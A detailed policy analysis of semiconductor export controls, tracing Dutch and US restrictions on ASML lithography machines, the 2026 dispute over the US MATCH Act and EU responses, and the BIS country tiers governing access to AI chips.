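The Netherlands now required a licence to export the newest DUV machines, as Washington had wanted, nearly 11 months after the United States imposed its own rules. The 1980Di could still be exported anywhere without a Dutch licence.

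### The American zero threshold

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which covered machines the Dutch had left out. It set the de minimis threshold at zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, if the machine was going to a factory that made advanced chips. This range began exactly where the Dutch one ended, so BIS seems to have drafted it to fill the gap. The rule took effect on 17 November.

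Many companies had told BIS that acting alone was a mistake, because foreign toolmakers would remove American parts from their products. BIS replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for agreement in Wassenaar, and that it had narrowed the rules to discourage such redesigns.

ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told analysts that the 1980 was "off limits for a handful of fabs" but that most of his Chinese customers could still buy it without a licence. The rule mattered much more politically, and on 24 October MPs from several parties pressed Schreinemacher about it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*. Amhaouch, a Christian Democrat, complained that Washington had changed the rules in the middle of the game. Hammelburg, from the liberal party D66, asked what countermeasures she would take.

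The Dutch minister planned no action against the American rule. She said the Americans had informed her about it only "in broad outline" and her officials were still studying the details, but the United States was as free as the Netherlands to act on its own view of its security. American law applied, she said, because ASML had an American site and used American parts. She did not consider the rule economic coercion, so the EU's anti-coercion instrument was not available, and she would not have wanted to use it anyway.

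Schreinemacher also told MPs that the Dutch government had examined the security risks and chosen which machines to control, while the US government had assessed the risks differently and gone further. The Netherlands changed its position 11 months later.

### The rush of late 2023

After its rule took effect in September 2023, the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the newly controlled machines to China through January 2024. Dylan cites reports that 21 DUV machines went to China in October and 16 in November. Those counts may include models that did not need a licence.

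China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and its share of immersion machine sales rose from 26 to 45 percent. The late shipments cannot explain all of the increase, because Chinese factories were also buying less advanced machines in large numbers. In 2024, after most shipments of the best models had stopped, China's share of immersion sales reached 70 percent.

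American officials were angry when they learned how much ASML was shipping. One told Dylan that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted Wennink in November 2023, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him personally that month. According to the same reports, Wennink offered to spy on China.

The volume seems to have surprised the Dutch government too, perhaps because of how it issued licences. In February 2024 it told parliament that it had granted only "a few" licences for China, but that each could cover several shipments. Officials could therefore approve few applications and still lose track of how many machines were leaving.

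On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had "recently" withdrawn part of one licence, for NXT:2050i and 2100i machines due to ship in 2023 (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). The government had therefore probably acted in late December, although Dylan places the revocation in January and refers to licences in the plural. ASML said the decision affected a small number of Chinese customers and would not materially change its 2023 results.

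MPs asked whether Washington had requested the revocation and what the Netherlands had received in return. The new trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, declined to answer in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024). He said only that a new assessment of the risks could lead the government to revise an earlier decision. He had been Rutte's national security adviser and was closely involved in the talks with Washington.

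The revocation ended the grace period a few weeks early. By then ASML had probably delivered most of the machines it had planned to ship.

### Taking the licences back

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own controls, from the next day, to machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. BIS had used the same limits (Staatscourant, *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2024). Since the American zero threshold lapses when the exporting country controls the same machine, ASML now had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for the 1970i and 1980i. The company had been struggling to follow two sets of requirements, and in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) it said it expected the change to "harmonize" licensing.

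Klever justified the extension by saying that the government now understood these older machines to be relevant to advanced chips with military uses. The United States had taken that position in October 2023, and Schreinemacher had described it as a different security analysis from her own. The Dutch may have learned something from Huawei's 7-nanometre chip, but the identical thresholds, and the legal effect of matching them, suggest that regaining control of the licences was at least as important a motive.

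The Dutch rule formally covers more sales than the American one did, because it applies to any buyer outside the EU, whereas the United States required a licence only for sales to advanced factories. But officials expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year after that, so the wider requirement probably added little work.

In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024), Klever insisted that the policy was about controlling exports, "not restricting" them. That is a fair description of the law, but it does not show how many applications the government refuses, and she would not discuss licences for particular destinations.

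The Dutch licence requirement also covers specially designed spare parts, software and technology, which the government treats as a way to control services. Bloomberg had reported in August 2024 that the government might not renew some of ASML's licences for parts and repairs in China. Klever said a licence requirement did not mean licences would stop. The Dutch government now largely controlled whether existing machines in China could be kept running, and this became a central issue in the 2026 dispute over the MATCH Act.

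### What former officials remember

Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials involved in the negotiations. The aim was to find out whether ASML had given the Netherlands leverage, which Dylan defines as the ability to change or constrain a leading power's decisions. Dylan coded the answers to some questions, including whether the Dutch would have acted on the same timeline without American pressure.

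The evidence is limited. Dylan spent only a few weeks on the research, interviewed a small group, and published the results in 2026 as a preview of a forthcoming paper. The interviewees are anonymous, and every quotation that Dylan attributes to a particular side comes from an American. Former Biden officials were also speaking after ASML's shipments had embarrassed them, and had reason to describe their earlier restraint as generosity.

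Some evidence points to Dutch influence. One former American official called the October 2022 controls a "bet" on getting the Dutch to agree fairly quickly. The Dutch rule came several months later, and ASML was still shipping after it. Interviewees also credited the Netherlands with a small team of technically strong officials, close cooperation with ASML, and the personal attention of Rutte and Van Leeuwen.

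But the same interviews contain strong evidence against the view that ASML gave the Netherlands much leverage. The Dutch and American governments had agreed the whole timetable in January 2023, so what looked like Dutch delay was part of the plan. ASML and the Dutch government were not always on the same side, and according to one American official, Wennink responded to criticism by blaming the government. Most importantly, no former American official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule, which one of them called a "pistol on the table". Dylan concludes that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage by itself, and sets out three demanding conditions that a middle power would have to meet.

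Dylan also considers whether the zero threshold of October 2023 helped the Dutch by letting them tell Beijing that Washington had coerced them. The parliamentary record does not support this very well, since Schreinemacher said a week after the announcement that it was not coercion and that the Americans were entitled to act. Chinese officials may have drawn their own conclusions, but she had given up the chance to make that argument.

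### Timing, scope and the decision to act

The Dutch had the most influence over timing. A planned delay can be a concession if one side asked for it, though Dylan counts the agreed timetable as evidence against Dutch influence. The interviews do not establish who asked for the delay. The United States could have claimed control over ASML's machines in October 2022 but chose to wait. Several former American officials now regret this, and one said that "we probably should have gone all out earlier on". The delay was worth a lot to ASML because its Chinese customers could buy its best DUV machines through most of 2023.

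The Netherlands influenced the scope of the controls, but only briefly. If the 1.50-nanometre threshold was a Dutch choice, that influence kept the 1980Di free of licence requirements for only 11 weeks, from 1 September to 17 November 2023. The threshold may instead have been a term of the January deal, in which case Washington went back on the agreement. Either way, the Netherlands eventually adopted the American limit.

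The Dutch had more lasting success with the form of their controls, which stayed neutral between countries and put few limits on Dutch engineers working in China. Dutch complaints may also have influenced the American rules by helping to bring etching and deposition tools into the October 2022 package. Dylan objects that Washington would not have controlled those tools unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. That is probably true, but the Dutch complaints could still have been a second reason.

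It is harder to judge whether the Netherlands would have adopted controls at all without American pressure. A former American official told Dylan that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to", and the other interviewees mostly agreed. But Dylan asked whether the Dutch would have acted on the same timeline, so someone who answered no might still believe that they would have restricted these machines a few years later.

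There are signs that the Dutch might have tightened their controls without American pressure. The 2020 framework came before the reported American request about DUV machines, and Dutch military intelligence had warned in its reports for 2021 and 2022 that China was seeking Dutch knowledge of lithography. In January 2025 the government announced that it would extend its controls again, to a few more technologies (Klever, 2025). Washington had exempted the Netherlands by name from its strictest equipment rules a month earlier, so the Dutch did not need the extension to escape those rules, though they may have wanted to protect the exemption. But Dylan finds that Dutch policy towards China had focused on reducing dependence on imports, and there is no public evidence that the government was preparing to require export licences for DUV machines before Washington asked.

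By 2023, refusing to restrict exports would not have kept the machines going to China for long. If the Netherlands had not required a licence, the United States could have required one, as it did for the 1980Di, so the Dutch were choosing whether their own officials or American ones would decide on licences.

The Netherlands' room to negotiate depended heavily on who was in the White House. Former officials told Dylan that the main reason for not using the product rule was Biden's commitment to alliances, and Sullivan has said publicly of allies that "you work with them rather than coerce them". Some also worried that using the rule would lead toolmakers to design out American parts. That concern would apply to any administration, but Biden's commitment to alliances was a preference, and the Netherlands had no way to make the next president share it.

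## Refusing extraterritorial rules: the dispute over the MATCH Act

In 2023 the Dutch government accepted that Washington could regulate some of ASML's older machines, and a year later it copied the American limits into its own law. In 2026 it is refusing a much larger demand. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would require American officials to restrict allied exports of chipmaking equipment where allied governments have not done so themselves. Biden could choose not to impose such restrictions, but the bill would take most of that choice away from future presidents.

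### What the bill requires

Members of the House of Representatives introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, and a group of senators introduced their own version 11 days later. Both versions mainly target China. They apply to any "allied supplier country", meaning one that makes the covered equipment and is not itself a target.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets this timetable, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

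1. Officials from the Commerce and State departments immediately start asking allied governments to match American controls.
2. Within 60 days, they give Congress a list of the covered equipment and Chinese factories.
3. Within 90 days, they tell Congress which allies have not matched and what incentives might persuade them.
4. Within 150 days, they either certify that every ally has matched or list those that have not, and they write American rules for exports from the listed countries.

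Officials can extend the last deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension.

To match American controls, an ally would have to refuse licences by default for the covered equipment anywhere in China. For certain Chinese factories, it would also have to refuse almost any item and any servicing. If it did not, American officials would impose the same restrictions. They could claim jurisdiction over the foreign machines, as they already do under the foreign direct product rule, or forbid the use of essential American components in machines bound for China. They could lift these rules if the ally later adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally then weakened its controls.

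The covered equipment includes every DUV immersion machine, whatever its overlay, so the thresholds that separated the Dutch and American rules in 2023 would no longer matter. It also includes some etching and deposition tools and everything that already needs an American licence for China. Officials could add other tools if China does not make comparable ones in high volume, even if those tools are not useful for advanced chips. These could include ASML's dry DUV machines, which fall outside the 45-nanometre limit in the current rules.

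The House bill names 15 Chinese companies in its introductory findings, including Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, and toolmakers such as NAURA. The Senate bill names only the first five. The definition of a covered factory matters more than either list because it includes any factory belonging to one of those five or to a Chinese toolmaker, even if the factory makes only simple chips, such as those used in washing machines. Both bills exempt existing foreign-owned plants, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, although these would still need the BIS licences they need now.

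Servicing includes repair, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely. A Dutch engineer who helped a technician at SMIC diagnose a machine fault by telephone would be servicing the machine.

### How the House and Senate versions differ

| | House bill, as introduced | Senate bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| How officials judge allies | One certificate that all have matched, or a list of those that have not | A separate certificate for each country |
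| Conditions for imposing controls | The ally has not matched | The ally has not matched, diplomacy is exhausted, and delay would materially harm US security |
| When a Chinese tool counts as a substitute | Comparable quality, made in "high volume" | Comparable quality, and enough output for 75 percent of demand in the target countries |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

An ally would have reason to care about the differences between the House and Senate versions, although ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls them identical in substance, apart from a friendlier tone in the Senate's. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) describes an agreement reached with "positive incentives" as the best route, and it would make officials certify that talks had failed before they imposed controls. An official who thought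 talks could still succeed could not honestly certify this, and apart from the 90-day extension, the bill does not specify what would happen then. On the other hand, the House's controls would expire after five years, while the Senate's would last until Congress repealed them.

### From committee to the defence bill

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8, according to the US Congress record. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). In June the Dutch government still did not know when either chamber would take the bill further.

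Supporters then tried to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. This worried the Dutch because few members want to vote against a defence bill over one provision on chip tools. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told his parliament on 26 November that the link to the defence bill had made adoption much more likely, and that undoing that link was his priority (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)).

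A controversy over Nvidia and the possible smuggling of AI chips to China intensified the debate that autumn. The bill covers the machines that make chips, so it would not stop the smuggling of finished Nvidia processors.

By 8 December the bill's prospects were less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might be left out of the defence bill if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Gallego still expects enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

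### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that allied sales undo American controls. If Lam Research cannot sell a tool to a Chinese factory but Tokyo Electron can sell a similar one, Lam loses a customer and the factory is little affected. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, replied that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage" (Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026)). They could both be right, because Sefcovic seems to mean that goods the EU restricts do not get past its controls, while the sponsors mostly object to sales that European law allows.

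The sponsors want to restrict servicing as well as sales, because factories need constant help to run foreign machines. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories, and that some experts think the tools would stop working within a year without those staff.

But the same article gives good reasons to doubt this. Most of those engineers are Chinese, and Chinese factories could hire them if their employers had to leave. Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, usually from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. It is unclear whether both would have to stop supplying lasers, and a Chinese company, RSLaser, might fill some of the gap. The servicing argument is therefore strongest for lithography parts and weaker for other repairs, especially since Chinese companies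 already make etching and deposition tools close to the standard that advanced chips require.

The third complaint is that American toolmakers bear the loss alone. This is largely accurate for servicing, because American rules bar Lam, KLA and Applied Materials from maintaining tools in advanced Chinese factories while Dutch and Japanese companies can continue. ChinaTalk estimates the revenue at stake as up to 25 percent of a company's income. That looks too high for ASML, whose entire Chinese business, including new machines, is about a fifth of its sales. The complaint is weaker for sales, since ASML has never been able to sell EUV machines to China and needs a Dutch licence for every immersion machine it sells there.

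Supporters add that years of negotiation have achieved little. Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their controls several times since 2023, so that claim is fair only if the goal is to refuse nearly all exports and end servicing.

ChinaTalk expects the bill to also limit what an American president could concede in talks with Beijing, because the president could no longer offer to relax controls on chipmaking tools. This might help allies too, since a Dutch minister who refused a Chinese order would have less reason to fear that Washington would soon reverse its policy, as it did over Nvidia's H200.

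### The Dutch and European answer

The Dutch government's main argument is that each country decides on its own export controls. Sjoerdsma made this argument in May in answers to parliamentary questions, writing that the Netherlands broadly shares its partners' security concerns about advanced chip technology but opposes the bill's reach into other countries (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*). He, the prime minister and another minister had already made this point in Washington while accompanying the Dutch king and queen. In June Sjoerdsma returned to press the case with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (The Standard, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*).

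The government also objects to the cost. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to Yam News's report on the US Congress. If China still accounted for a fifth of ASML's sales by then, ASML would lose about half of its Chinese sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, which seems to assume that ASML would lose nearly all its Chinese business. Members of parliament asked whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break contracts for machines it had already sold. Sjoerdsma replied only that the effect would depend on the detailed American rules and any exceptions.

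A third argument is that limiting sales would push ASML's Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said this in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. ASML has an obvious interest in this claim. It is convincing for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are close behind, but less so for lithography, where they are far behind. China already requires its chip factories to buy half their equipment at home, so it will try to replace foreign tools whether or not the bill passes. The bill could still speed this up, because factories that can no longer buy or maintain foreign machines will accept worse Chinese ones.

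The Dutch government became much blunter on 26 November, when Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that "we will not simply be told what to do" (Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). In October 2023 his predecessor had said that Washington was free to act on its own view of its security. The shift partly reflects a change of government, but the stakes are also different, since the 2023 rule affected a handful of Chinese factories and the MATCH Act would affect all of China.

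The next day ten members of parliament proposed a motion urging the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. Several ministers raised the bill by video with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, at the 30 November meeting where Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. Xinhua reported that Sefcovic expressed "serious concerns" and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". His response was firm but milder than the rejection the ten members had sought.

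French support was also cautious at first. The trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that France was worried but would wait to see what Congress decided. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, stood beside President Macron in Paris and called the restrictions "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). Germany has a more direct interest than France because some of ASML's suppliers are German. One of them, Zeiss, warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately.

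Around the same time, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for more talks on 9 and 10 December.

Japanese toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, face the same 150-day deadline. Any opposition from the Japanese government has been much less visible than the Dutch campaign. Sjoerdsma confirmed that the Netherlands was discussing the bill with other countries that have the technology, but called the talks confidential. Japan may prefer to keep tightening its own controls, as it proposed to do in October, and argue privately that it already does enough.

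### Refusing the control or refusing the imposition

Dutch ministers emphasise their objection to another government imposing the control, rather than to the control itself. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports a similar position from the EU, which says it shares the American aim but warns against coercion.

The Dutch would probably still refuse the same controls if Washington dropped the deadline and asked politely. Sjoerdsma insists that officials must judge each application on its merits and that export control is not an export ban, whereas the bill would make refusal the default. He also describes the Dutch approach as "surgical", which is hard to reconcile with restricting every immersion machine and all servicing at some factories. The government is sincere about sovereignty, but it also objects to the controls themselves.

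Both versions of the bill accept allied policies with "the same practical effect" as a countrywide ban, so the Netherlands would not have to name China in its rules. It already refuses every sale of EUV machines to China under rules that name no country, and it could do the same with DUV machines. It objects to the number of sales it would have to refuse more than to the legal form.

Objecting to the imposition of US rules helps the Netherlands build a coalition, because Portugal and Sweden can agree that Congress should not write European export rules without sharing the Dutch view of how dangerous a particular Chinese factory is. This argument would be weaker if Washington replaced the ultimatum with an offer of lower tariffs in return for the same controls. Dutch ministers would then have to defend ASML's Chinese sales on their merits, and some of their partners might prefer the tariff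 cut.

Gallego objects to the bill's content, which he considers too broad. An amendment that addressed his objection might drop some equipment or allow some servicing but keep the deadline and the threat. ASML would gain a lot from that version, but the Dutch government would still have to oppose it on principle.

### Lobbying and non-enforcement

Lobbying is the only form of refusal that can stop the bill before it becomes law. The Dutch have lobbied at every level, and Gallego's doubts suggest that at least some senators are open to changes. But there is no evidence that Dutch lobbying caused those doubts, and American toolmakers that would benefit from the bill can lobby too. The bill also has support in both parties, as shown by the committee vote and by its sponsors, who include Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Even if the Dutch succeeded in delaying it, they would have to make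 the same case to a new Congress in 2027.

If the bill passes, Sjoerdsma plans to ask the American administration not to enforce it. This might work for a while, because the administration has been reluctant to tighten chip controls, and ChinaTalk expects it to do little more than the minimum. The White House has reportedly told the EU that the bill is Congress's own initiative, which suggests that the White House is not leading the campaign for it. The House version would also carry over an exemption in American export law that limits lawsuits over such rules, so a competitor would struggle to force the administration to act.

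The bill gives officials less room than usual to avoid acting, though. It orders them to write the regulations and to certify to Congress every year that all covered exports need a licence and face refusal by default. An administration that ignored these orders would have to admit it to the members who wrote the bill or mislead them. If it published the regulations but did not enforce them, ASML would probably comply anyway, because a later president could punish the company for past sales. The request therefore protects ASML only if officials never write the rules for Dutch exports, or write them narrowly.

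### The EU's two legal instruments

Asked in June whether Dutch or European law could protect companies from the bill, Sjoerdsma (2026) said that EU law offers several ways to mitigate the effects of foreign extraterritorial rules, but he would not discuss using any of them against a bill that Congress had not passed.

The older is the blocking statute, Council Regulation 2271/96, which the EU adopted in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It lists certain foreign laws in an annex and forbids EU companies to comply with them. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue for damage the laws cause them. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected. When it added renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, the change took effect about two months after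 adoption, so the EU could probably act within the bill's 150 days.

The statute would then require ASML to ignore the American rule. But ASML depends on American lasers, software and staff, and BIS could cut it off from all of them. European companies faced a similar choice over Iran in 2018, and many, including the French oil company Total, left the country despite the statute. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply with the foreign rule if refusing would seriously damage it, and ASML would have a very strong case. The statute would either exempt the company that the Netherlands wants to protect or expose it to American penalties, as Britain's orders exposed John Brown in 1982.

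China is creating a similar conflict. Sjoerdsma described a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial laws, including a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help implement them. If ASML obeyed an American servicing ban, China could put it on that list. With the blocking statute in force, ASML would also be breaking European law.

The newer anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, targets the foreign government and does not involve the company. It lets the EU respond when another country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can raise tariffs, restrict access to public contracts or limit trade in services, among other things.

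The MATCH Act fits this definition much better than the American rule of October 2023 did, because it threatens restrictions on Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changes its own controls. The 2023 rule regulated certain machines without demanding any change in Dutch law. Washington would probably answer that it has a legitimate security concern and that the bill begins with diplomacy. Both points would count, because the EU has to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

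The harder problems are getting enough votes and acting in time. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. Together that is slightly longer than 150 days, although the EU could start early because a threat is enough to open a case. The decision needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the five governments that backed it on 30 November represent only about 45 percent. Backing a Dutch complaint carries no risk for those five, but some might hesitate over a trade conflict because American retaliation could hurt them badly.

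The instrument may be more useful as a threat. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) describes preparations in Brussels for a possible trade confrontation. But the threat would mainly pressure an administration that blames Congress for the bill. Once the MATCH Act is part of the defence bill, the president could veto it only by rejecting the whole package.

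### Machines without American parts

ASML and other toolmakers could try to remove American parts from their machines, and this is feasible for some parts. Gigaphoton already makes lasers for DUV machines, so ASML does not have to rely on Cymer for all of them.

The bill would still cover redesigned machines, because both versions use the presumption in the December 2024 rules that the chips inside a machine were made with American technology.

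Redesigning the machines without American components would also mean that Washington could no longer block one simply by telling a supplier in San Diego not to deliver. ASML would have less to fear from a BIS order cutting it off from American goods. But ASML would need far longer than 150 days to find new suppliers, redesign the machines and satisfy customers that they still print accurately. Machines already in Chinese factories would still contain American parts.

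The United States risks gradually losing control. Each toolmaker that replaces an American supplier reduces the sales that fund American research and makes Washington rely more on the broadest and most disputed part of its legal claim.

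## Ranking countries for access to AI chips

Governments whose companies sell chipmaking tools worry about the MATCH Act. Poland, Brazil and Malaysia have no toolmaker like ASML to protect, but their cloud companies, universities and ministries want AI chips, and how easily they can get them depends on how Washington classifies their country. BIS has sorted countries three times since October 2023. Poland went from no restriction to a fixed quota and back without changing its own policy.

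### How BIS counts computing power

BIS sets its thresholds and quotas in total processing performance (TPP). For one chip, the sum is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly the same. BIS multiplies by the length of the numbers because otherwise a chip would seem to double in power when its user chose numbers half as long. TPP ignores memory, so the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory, gets the same score even though it runs many models faster.

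Since October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also restricts some weaker chips that have high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them to match the more powerful chips.

The two TPP figures that matter most for middle powers are the national quota of 790 million in the January 2025 diffusion rule and the limit of 12 million in the November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

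| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips in 790 million | Chips in 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 49,900 | 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 21,900 | 330 |
| Rubin generation | about 140,000 | 5,600 | 86 |

The Rubin score is an estimate based on Nvidia's advertised training speed, and BIS might calculate it differently. A fixed threshold covers fewer chips with each generation. Nvidia sells its newest chips in racks of 72, so a customer renting little more than one Rubin rack would reach 12 million.

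Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 50,000 H100s would need about two months to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which the diffusion rule began to restrict models, while 760 H100s would need more than ten years. But 760 H100s would still be useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, a strong model released in December 2024, and 760 H100s could supply those hours in about five months.

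### From China to the Gulf, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, BIS extended its China controls to the other arms-embargoed countries and to roughly 20 more that it already treated as security or missile technology risks. These included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Vietnam and Kazakhstan.

China remained the target of the October 2023 rules. *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes them as reinforcing the earlier limits on what China could buy. BIS restricted the Gulf states because chips might reach China through them, and it was much more willing to approve sales to them than to China. Even so, a data-centre company in Abu Dhabi, unlike a competitor in Warsaw or Singapore, now had to wait for Washington to approve each large order.

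In September 2024 BIS began letting data centre operators in the restricted countries apply once for approval to receive chips. Officials from several American departments would examine an operator's security, its customers and its ties to China. If they approved it, suppliers could ship chips to it without a separate licence for each order. The operator had to file regular reports and accept inspections, and Washington could also ask the host government for assurances. BIS was now judging operators as well as countries, so a careful operator in a country it had doubts about could earn better treatment than other operators there.

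BIS had little time to try this out, because four months later it absorbed the scheme into a ranking of the whole world.

### The diffusion rule

BIS published the diffusion rule a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence for accelerators going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on a country's tier.

Eighteen partners had almost free access: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. At the bottom were Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, where BIS would refuse applications. Everyone else, well over 100 countries, went into the middle tier. Buyers there had four routes:

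| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer not tied to an embargoed country | 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s |
| National quota | Buyers without company approval | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s |
| National approval | Approved companies from the middle tier | Rising to 5,064 million TPP per company and country by the end of 2027, about 320,000 H100s |
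| Universal approval | Approved companies from the United States or the 18 partners | A quarter of the company's computing power outside those countries, and 7 percent in any one middle-tier country |

A government could double its national quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. American companies with universal approval also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

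The quota applied only to buyers without approval, so it did not cap the number of chips in a country. An American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have put the equivalent of 70,000 in Poland, more than all of Poland's unapproved buyers could import together. Poland might then have hosted plenty of computing power, but American managers would have decided who could rent it and on what terms.

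BIS also restricted model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model without its developer. Companies would have needed permission to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending them to a partner country would have been easy, but in the middle tier the recipient would have had to meet security conditions or the company would have needed a licence. BIS exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It also claimed authority over some weights that companies produced abroad on controlled chips, using the same reasoning as the foreign direct product rule.

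### Objections from the middle tier

Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel all objected to their place in the ranking. Portugal was a founding member of NATO, and Poland spent a larger share of its GDP on defence in 2024 than any other member. Israel is one of the United States' closest military partners, and Nvidia employs thousands of engineers there.

Switzerland had a practical complaint about its quota. Its national supercomputer, Alps, contains more than 10,000 Nvidia processors about as powerful as an H100. Chips already in place did not count, but another machine of that size would have used over a fifth of the Swiss quota through 2027 unless its operator won approval. BIS also gave every country in the middle tier the same quota, 790 million units of total processing performance, so Malta could import as much as India.

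The choice of partners was also hard to reconcile with BIS's own earlier judgement. In December 2024, BIS put Poland, Portugal and Switzerland on its list of countries exempt from the new chipmaking tool rules, but left out South Korea and Taiwan, which became partners in January. The December list concerned exporters of tools, while the January list concerned buyers of chips. Still, a Polish official could fairly ask why BIS trusted Poland to restrict its exports to China but not to safeguard the chips it imported.

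The European Commission was concerned that the tiers split the EU, with ten members classed as partners and 17 not. Goods move freely inside the EU's single market, so a German company can normally send a server from Frankfurt to Warsaw as easily as to Munich. Under the diffusion rule, sending it to Warsaw would have been a re-export that needed American permission or an exception. A cloud company based in Germany could apply for universal approval, while one based in Poland could apply only for national approval, which gave founders and investors a reason to prefer Germany.

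On the day the rule was published, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maros Sefcovic issued a statement calling the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and asking that all its members be able to buy chips without limits. They did not propose any European countermeasure, and the rule's requirements would not apply for another four months.

### The case for the tiers

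Biden officials answered that few ordinary buyers would notice the rule. Most universities and companies order far fewer than 1,700 H100s a year, and the largest cloud companies could get approval once and then build almost anywhere. The officials also said the rule was more predictable than the system it replaced, under which Gulf buyers had waited months for answers on individual orders.

The officials gave two security reasons for a cap. It makes smuggling harder to hide, because a country of ten million people that imports several hundred thousand accelerators is probably not using them all. The officials also wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and among its closest allies. American companies were planning very large data centres in the Gulf, where energy is cheap, and a government could seize a cluster on its territory, steal from it or use it as leverage.

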